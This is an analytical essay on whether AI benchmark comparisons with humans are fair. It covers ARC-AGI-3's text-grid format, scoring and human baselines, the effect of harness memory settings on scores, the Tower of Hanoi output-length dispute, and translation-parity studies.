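Language models also miscount symbols that are already separated, so tokenization can't explain all their counting errors. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 versions of language models to count long rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a". Every model counted reliably up to some length, far below the amount of text it could take in, and then abruptly failed. Beyond that length, models often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Versions that reasoned first used several times as many tokens but got little further, and some did worse.

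Dai and Fan conclude that models don't follow a general rule for counting but use up a limited stock of internal states, much as a child counting on their fingers runs out of fingers. They did not test people, but someone who had to count several hundred identical a's on a screen without pointing or making marks would probably lose their place too. Unlike the models, most people would notice this and start again, using a pencil to keep track.

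## ARC-AGI-3: a coloured screen for people, a grid of numbers for models

People see the games of ARC-AGI-3 as coloured pictures, while models receive them as grids of digits. A token can hide the letters of a word, but each digit in a grid can have its own token. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between human and model scores comes from the difference between pictures and grids.

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation and builds on puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing the top and bottom objects. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, contains harder puzzles of the same kind.

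ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games, 25 of them public. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the board has 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Players move by pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking a cell, and the board doesn't change between moves. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so players have to discover both by trying things. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, and the first is deliberately easy.

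### One board in two forms

People play on a screen, but according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models get only a text version of each board. OpenAI's tokenizer uses about one token per character for this text, so each board takes at least 4,096 tokens.

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that people and AI received "identical information". In Shannon's sense this is right, because a program can turn the picture into numbers and back without error. The difference is one of recoding, and it mainly affects the layout. If software writes out a board row by row, the cell in row r and column c (both counted from zero) comes at position

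64r + c

so a cell's right-hand neighbour is one place further on, and the cell below it is 64 places further on. On a five-by-five board, a hollow square in colour 3 becomes 0000003330030300333000000. A person who sees the picture recognises a square at once, whereas a reader of the string has to work out which 3s belong together.

### How the score works

Models score by finishing levels in few moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is

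S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the human count for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

The equation in the technical report puts the 1.15 cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But the text beside it and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 1.15, or 115%. The cap therefore applies after squaring, and a model reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

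Later levels count for more. If a model finishes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a six-level game, a model that finishes every level using twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. A model that matches people on the first five levels and fails the last scores 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

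When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Testers stop a model when it has taken five times as many actions as a human, and a level finished at that limit earns 4% of its full score. If every game had six levels, finishing the first two levels of each game at that limit would earn 0.6% overall, so models rarely got past the opening levels.

Slightly higher scores are harder to interpret. A model that finished every level of every game at the limit would score 4%, while one that matched people on the first level of each six-level game and then got stuck would score 4.8%. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a launch-day thread that lairv started on the discussion site Hacker News, one commenter complained about this and wanted to know how many problems a model could solve, separately from how efficiently.

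### Who is the human?

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco according to the technical report, or 458 according to the later account of the human data. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. Chollet wrote in the Hacker News thread that many of them were unemployed or under-employed, and that the foundation had not "tested Stanford grad students".

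ARC Prize's best-known claim about these people is that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that didn't meet that standard, so its selection rule guaranteed the 100%.

The published records for the 25 public games give a better idea of a typical result. In 145 of the 342 recorded attempts (42%), the player finished every level. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

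The human baseline h comes from the same sessions. It was at first the second-lowest number of actions that anyone had needed for the level. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize changed it to the median on 14 April 2026 because it had found that luck could decide who came second on some levels. At the same time, it raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

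The baseline is now the upper median among people who finish the level, which is the third-best result if four or five finish. On hard levels, this "median human" does much better than the median tester. Only two of the 14 people who tried the last level of bp35 finished it, and the baseline is the slower one's result.

A score of 100% thus means matching a typical successful player on every level, but OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A commenter in the launch thread had asked for this kind of figure, proposing an imaginary AI that copies a randomly chosen tester in each game.

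momom2, a critic who posted on LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to produce the result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, because that figure is the share of games that somebody solved, while the AI figure measures efficiency. But putting people on the AI's scale still leaves them at roughly 48% against less than 1%, so the choice of measure did not create the gap at launch.

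The 48% should also be read with caution because it applies to the public games, whereas ARC Prize ranks models on a "semi-private" set. The technical report says the public games are easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. Any difference in difficulty hardly matters when models score 1%, but it would matter for a model that scored 45%.

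The testers may also have been capable of more. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although people had 20 minutes before staff prompted them to stop. Because sessions had a fixed length and each solved game earned $5, testers could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying another.

### The same 100% in ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's leaderboard also listed people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which again meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle, or part of it, within two tries. Nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. According to the foundation's chart, an average of about 4.8 of them solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, so the average tester scored about 50%. A model that scored 60% was far below the listed human figure but above the average tester.

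For the original puzzles, the leaderboard listed 98%, the score of one actual person. Anyone comparing the two human figures could conclude that people found ARC-AGI-2 slightly easier, although its puzzles took them about 300 seconds on average and the original ones about 30.

Researchers also disagree about the human score on the original puzzles. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 97%, while *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 64% on one public set. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision network trained only on ARC puzzles scored 60.4%, and describes this as closing the gap to average human performance. That description fits the 64% average, but if the human score is 97%, the gap would still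 be about 37 points.

### Is eyesight a harness?

In the launch thread, a commenter called causal told Chollet that eyesight "feels like a 'harness'" that people get to use and language models don't. The commenter suspected that the human testers would also have scored 0% if given the raw data instead of a picture.

Chollet replied, with a winking face, that the foundation could restrict the test to robots that came to the centre and used a keyboard, mouse and screen. He added that this would be several orders of magnitude harder for current AI. The commenter causal agreed, and said it would give people even more of an advantage. The commenter argued that a test designed around human strengths doesn't measure general intelligence.

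Chollet's robots would get the same input as people, much like a StarCraft program that had to use a screen and mouse. But a robot might fail because it couldn't control the mouse, which would reveal little about its reasoning. The reply shows that the text version spares AI some difficulties that people face, but not that the remaining difference is harmless.

Another commenter defended the test, saying that both sides had received their "customary inputs", and expected any general intelligence to cope with almost any plain-text version of the same data. This is a reasonable defence of a system claim about how models play through a text interface. However, many current models also accept images, so custom alone is no reason to choose text. ARC Prize's leaderboard is open to models that can't process images, and all of them can take text. Using text makes the models easier to compare with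 each other, but somewhat weakens the comparison with people.

Nobody appears to have tested people on the grids of numbers. Beger and colleagues say this hasn't been done for the ARC-style puzzles they used. Printing the digits in rows wouldn't closely match what a model receives, because people would still see which digits lie above one another. To prevent that, testers would have to read the digits aloud or show them one at a time. People would probably do terribly, but as with the token numbers for "strawberry", this would mainly show that the format doesn't suit them.

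### What one good harness can prove

ARC Prize wanted the main challenge of ARC-AGI-3 to be reasoning rather than perception, and the technical report presents evidence that it succeeded. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that neither perceiving the board nor the text format is a limiting factor, since a model with the right strategy can solve such games in the current format.

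The TR87 result shows that the numbers contain what a player needs and that Opus 4.6 could extract it somehow. But the Duke harness let the model write and run Python code to search and transform the record of the game. Code can list the cells that changed after a move or group cells of one colour into objects, which is a large part of what eyesight does for a person. The model's success with the harness therefore doesn't rule out perception as the problem without it.

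The zero in BP35 doesn't show what effect the format has either. Suppose a model scores zero unless it has both a usable view of the board and a good strategy. The harness may then have supplied either or both in TR87, and the model may still have lacked either in BP35. Measuring the effect of the format would require changing it, but ARC Prize changed the harness and gave the model numbers every time.

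### The same level as numbers and as a picture

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, did so in a small experiment that October. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the game ls20 with the same instructions but different versions of the board. People need about 10 actions for this level. The last column gives each result's score under the scoring formula.

| What the model received | Actions | Level score |
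|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 200–300, level not finished | 0% |
| A picture | 12–24 | 17–69% |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 | 69% |
| The ability to run code as well | 6 | 115% |

On this level, the model failed when given the numbers but came close to human play when given a picture instead. If that held generally, ARC Prize's conclusion would be wrong for models without code.

This was only one trial on one easy level, though, which should produce a single count, so it isn't clear where the ranges come from. Banwait had also entered ARC Prize's competition with a system built on the idea that perception is the main obstacle.

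The rest of the paper gives less support to that idea. On a harder level of ls20, the model failed with pictures alone but succeeded in six actions after Banwait told it what the objects were for and how the game worked. Banwait counts the earlier failure as one of perception. But a player can see a small cross on the board without knowing that stepping on it changes another object, and players of ARC-AGI-3, including people with perfect eyesight, are supposed to discover that for themselves.

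Banwait also ran the full system on all 25 public games. It scored 63.5% with its map and written description of the board, and 59.4% without them. Each score came from a single run, and the runs differed in a few other settings, so the four-point difference may not be a real effect. In both runs the model could examine the board with code. Together, the results suggest that a picture can help a lot when the model has no other way to find the objects, but much less when it can write a program to find them. That would also explain how Opus 4.6 could solve TR87 from numbers.

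### Older puzzles given as text and as images

On the older puzzles, models usually did better with text than with pictures. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse than the text-only GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles.

Beger and colleagues found the same with later models on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when given text and 5.6% when given images, while people, who saw images, solved 73%. Letting o3 run Python code didn't improve its text score. It raised the image score to 29.2%, partly because o3 could use image-processing software to recover the grid. A researcher could report that o3 was slightly better than people or far worse, depending on the format.

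The researchers also asked the models for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it matched the one the puzzle's designer intended. With images and code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid, so the image scores understated their competence.

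When models received the puzzles as text, their scores overstated how well they had grasped the intended rules. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. A person looking at the picture couldn't have used this rule, because the colour numbers existed only in the text version.

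The comparison with people is incomplete because the researchers had rules from people only for correct answers, and about 19% of those rules were unclear or missing. The models' training may also have included the digits used to represent colours. ARC Prize's technical report quotes Gemini 3 correctly identifying colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta in a puzzle that didn't explain the code, which suggests that its training data included many such puzzles.

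Pictures hurt on these puzzles but helped a lot in Banwait's experiment, perhaps partly because the two tasks require different things of the model. Zhang and colleagues divided ARC puzzles into two steps, finding the rule and applying it, and changed the format of each.

| Model | Text for both steps | Images to find the rule, text to apply it | Images for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
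| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped models find the rule, raising scores by about three points on average, but lowered scores by about 14 points when the models also had to apply the rule to the images. Models could see a general pattern in a picture but often confused neighbouring cells, and in an ARC puzzle one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. In the first level of ls20, the model only has to see roughly where things are and choose a direction. Small errors may matter more in games that require clicking on an exact cell. The models also differ in age, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may handle images better than its predecessors.

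### Separating perception errors from reasoning errors

A model that misreads the board will probably also find the wrong rule, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the first error was in perception or reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They had a model describe each image in a puzzle separately, in words, so that it could not yet find the rule by comparing them. The model then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

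On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. In ACRE, a model has to infer which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 34.5% using its own descriptions and 82.5% using GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so most of the difference between the two models on this test came from perception.

Wang and colleagues also read through the models' reasoning on samples of puzzles and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misread puzzle counts as a perception error even if the model would have failed to solve it anyway. Perfect perception might therefore prevent fewer than 80% of the failures.

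In the paper's sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions prevented 15 perception errors, reducing the total from 39 to 24. This produced only seven more correct answers, raising the total from 6 to 13. In the other eight cases, better perception exposed a problem with reasoning, and reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13.

The 80% comes from old models that received images, so it can't be applied to current models playing ARC-AGI-3 from numbers, but the same method could be. Testers could give a model the numbers, a picture, or an accurate list of the objects and their positions that leaves out what the objects do. Running each version on many games, with and without code, would show how much of the gap comes from the format. Banwait's experiment is a first step toward this, but it covers too little to be conclusive.

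Teams that could choose the format mostly chose pictures. According to ARC Prize, all three winners of its first prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems in June 2026 gave their models images of the board. The leading team also gave its model the text grid, and credited its gains to mixing formats and to better underlying models.

The strongest models may not need the help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September 2026 with a harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. It apparently still played from text. It represented the boards in its own compact notation, with coordinates for the objects and short rules for how they interacted. A grid of numbers therefore doesn't prevent near-perfect play. But GPT-6 Astra differs from the models of March 2026 in many ways besides how well it reads a grid, so its success doesn't show what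 held them back.

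## ARC-AGI-3: how much of the game a model may remember

How much of an ARC-AGI-3 game a model can remember depends on its harness. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the official harness had been deleting much of the information its models needed to learn a game, and that their scores rose steeply when the harness stopped deleting it.

### What the official harness deleted

At each turn, the harness sent the model a record of the game, ending with the current board. The model reasoned privately, sometimes at length, and replied with an action. The harness accepts exactly one per reply, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. The harness then passed the action to the game, added the new board to the record and began the next turn.

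OpenAI found that the harness removed material at two points in this loop. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions that had led to them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation.

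A board takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 boards. By the hundredth move, more than half of the game was no longer in the record. Testers allow a model five times as many actions as people take. On a level that people finish in ten actions, a model could therefore take 50 and lose the record of the level's start.

Suppose a model discovers at move 8 that stepping on a cross rotates another object. At move 20, it has lost its reasoning but still has the boards, so it can work out the rule again. This is closer to recoding than to information loss, although the model has to repeat the work every turn and may reach a different answer. By move 60, the boards from move 8 are gone too, and that evidence is lost unless the model restated the rule in a later note.

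The human testers kept their own thoughts and their memory of the whole session, but they had no scratch pad, as ARC Prize points out, and nobody can recall the last 42 boards cell by cell. The harness gave the model an exact record of recent play while removing earlier play and the model's own thinking.

Two months before OpenAI's report, ARC Prize had examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why models were failing. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 as unable to settle on a theory. In a game about mirrored movement, the model noticed the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model and did not discuss the harness as a cause. But a player who loses all their reasoning after each move would probably behave much the same way.

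Forgetting is an imperfect explanation for these failures. ARC Prize's account of GPT-5.5 comes from a special run that prompted the model to describe its thinking, so the official runs may have looked different. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 failed, since that model had nearly the opposite problem of holding on to wrong theories. It finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then applied the same mistake to the second level and got stuck.

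### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings changed. The software now kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also replaced truncation with compaction, so when a conversation got too long, the software summarised it and continued from the summary. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and says it trains its models to work this way.

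On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

How much the two settings narrowed the gap with people depends on the human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48%, and the gap with that score shrank by 72%, from 34.7 points to 9.7. The gap with the official human reference of 100% shrank by only 29%.

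Both runs used the same model weights, so the 13.3% score understated what the model could do. OpenAI says that each setting helped but gives scores only for the two together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI was also testing its own model, and only on the public games.

Also, only the model's conditions changed. To give people the old harness's conditions, testers could run each game as a relay, with a new player for every move. Each player would see the last 42 boards and a few short notes from previous players, then choose one action. ARC Prize's human tests included nothing like this. People would almost certainly score below 48%, and it would be useful to know how far below.

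### Should every model get the same harness?

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that its official scores come from a standardised setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons between models are fair. If each company could choose its own setup, a higher score might come from better software rather than a better model. The Decoder explains that the foundation also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the task.

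Harnesses built for the benchmark are a concern because a leaderboard that allowed them would mostly reflect the skill of the people who built them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. That score is somewhat inflated because when the model scored below 80 on a game, it got a second run at a higher reasoning setting and the better result counted.

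However, a shared harness does not affect every model equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when software deletes that reasoning than a model trained without it. The Decoder adds that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models were not tested with the same harness.

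In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder reported that the ARC Prize team credited the lead to better reasoning. OpenAI's experiment, published days later, makes it likely that some of the lead came from the harness. But it doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better player, despite the headline about beating Opus 5, because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and the 30.2% comes from the semi-private set.

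Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, then said that testers still could not use harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. They could use general settings that were available to any customer and that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

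That rule excludes Schema and allows compaction, which seems right. Other cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its general-purpose harness. The kit wasn't written for these games, but it does far more than switch on a setting.

Memory can also be kept in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC Prize competition entry that stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files that outlast any one context window. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't isolate the files' contribution.

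### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness, a plain one used for every provider's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's maker designed, which for Astra are preserved private reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

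| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
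| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning affected the model's score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, so no single number can correct a Standard score for missing memory. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six results. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so the small lead of high effort over max effort may be chance.

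In the bottom row, where effort was set to none, the model should have had little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping more of the visible conversation, either in full or in summary.

Oddly, Astra also did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible notes, which are kept for the next move, while a model on low reasoning does so privately and loses that work. Some models in the letter-counting tests similarly spelled words out in their replies when reasoning was off. Someone could check this explanation against the published replays.

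The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses across the public and semi-private games. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

With the adapter at max effort, in the run that scored 98.6% (not the one that scored 99.9%), Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It was therefore more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

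### Two questions

ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory features its maker built for it. The foundation now reports both results and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

Both scores support system claims. The adapter score is better evidence for a capacity claim about discovering rules and planning. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no code for analysing boards, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. Its failures on the Standard harness therefore seem largely due to losing track of what it had learned.

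The Standard harness arguably tests the ability to keep track of information, which an agent needs when it works on a project for weeks and has to decide what to write down. The human testers didn't face that test, because they kept their memories without having to choose what to save. The adapter is therefore closer to the human conditions on this point, though not an exact match. ARC Prize's policy of trying to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI doesn't settle which comparison is fairer, because the same procedure cuts a model's memory but leaves a person's intact.

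### Scores from different harnesses in one column

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as evidence of a huge leap in two months, but the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake itself, and gives the proper comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%.

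Of the 92.1-point gain in the mistaken comparison, 54.9 points come from changing the model while keeping the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from then changing Astra's harness. Reversing the order would probably give a different split, as it did with video frame rates, but calculating it requires an adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games. The closest result is OpenAI's own 38.3% on the public games.

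TNW's headline exaggerates in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, so the harness alone can't explain a score near 100%. Astra also played much better than its predecessor when both used the plain harness.

ARC Prize's *Results* page makes the mistake easy to repeat because it doesn't label the harness, although the foundation promises a label in its policy. The page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. In November, ARC Prize added GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

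The Standard scores for two of these models are much lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in the AI newsletter issue *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another issue, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the 97.72% on the results page is presumably an adapter score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
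|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Which of the November models comes first depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by about nine on the Standard harness. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the strongest models. The Standard scores still separate them, but the differences partly reflect how well each model handles losing its memory.

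### The Tower of Hanoi

A similar dispute in 2025 concerned how much a model could write. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move.

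To move n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and move the others back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens, the answer for 15 disks is roughly 330,000 tokens long, while Apple's limit for a response was 64,000.

Lawsen made this objection in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He also pointed out that some of Apple's larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk tower. The first two objections hold, because a model can't be expected to print an answer that doesn't fit or to solve an impossible puzzle. But the program is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

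Some of Apple's findings still hold. The models already failed at ten disks, where the full answer takes only about 10,000 tokens. They also reasoned less as the puzzles approached the failure size, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Rare slips are also more likely to spoil a long answer. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 1,023 in a row right. Many people would presumably slip somewhere too, but Apple tested no people. Rare slips can't explain the failures on river crossings, though. One model reliably solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that needs only 11 moves.

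## Tests whose format put people at a disadvantage

A test's format can handicap people, just as deleting a model's notes or capping the length of its answer can make the model look weaker than it is. The handicap is easy to overlook when testers apply the same rule to both sides. Well-known comparisons in translation, medicine and text prediction all raise this problem, but the evidence that it changed the result is much stronger for translation than for the other two.

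### Translation judged one sentence at a time

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's translations and their scores for human ones.

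Microsoft paid bilingual people online to rate translations. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the human translations 68.5. Google Translate scored 54.1, so the raters could tell a weak system from a strong one.

Under this definition, a test that misses real differences makes parity easier to reach. To guard against this, Microsoft planted damaged translations to catch careless raters and repeated the test on different samples of sentences. It also claimed parity only for this language pair and kind of text. But the raters always saw sentences in isolation.

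The result also depended on which human translations the system was compared with. Microsoft commissioned its own translations because it considered the official ones, which came with the test set, faulty. The official translations scored 62.1, significantly below Microsoft's system.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, reused Microsoft's human and machine translations but changed what raters saw. They hired professional translators to compare the two versions side by side and choose the better one or declare a tie. The raters judged both single sentences in random order and whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group also saw the Chinese text and judged which version better conveyed its meaning (adequacy). Another saw only the English and judged which version was better English (fluency).

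| Question | What raters saw | Preferred the human version | Tie | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

On adequacy, the question closest to Microsoft's, the machine was slightly ahead on sentences and clearly behind on articles. Leaving out ties, raters chose the human version in 86 of 189 decisions about sentences and 104 of 178 about articles. If raters had no real preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time for sentences and about 3% for articles.

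### What a single sentence hides

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, whereas a human translator can read the whole article. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, because the mistake is that the name changes between sentences. Raters also need context to spot other errors, such as the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word.

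This information loss affected the judges rather than the test takers. The translators' extra work was there in their translations, but the raters never received the sentences that would have revealed it. The format suited the machine because the raters judged the text in the same units the machine used to translate it.

A simpler explanation, which may be partly right, is that a whole article gives raters about eight times as much text, making small differences in quality easier to notice. But raters had slightly preferred the machine's sentences, and if that preference was real, more text of the same kind should have increased the machine's lead instead of reversing it.

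Läubli and colleagues assumed from the start that professional translators were still better than machines, and regarded a test that failed to show this as insensitive. Anyone who judges tests this way will end up choosing ones that people win. The better argument for testing whole articles is that people rarely read news one random sentence at a time.

### Easier texts and more lenient raters

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found other features of Microsoft's test that had favoured the machine. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translators tend to simplify, and the translated sentences had a less varied vocabulary than those originally written in Chinese. The machine was therefore often translating these simpler sentences back into English.

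Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the translations again. The raters read sentences in their original order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one. A statistical method turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Texts | Raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
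| Originally English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Originally Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 |
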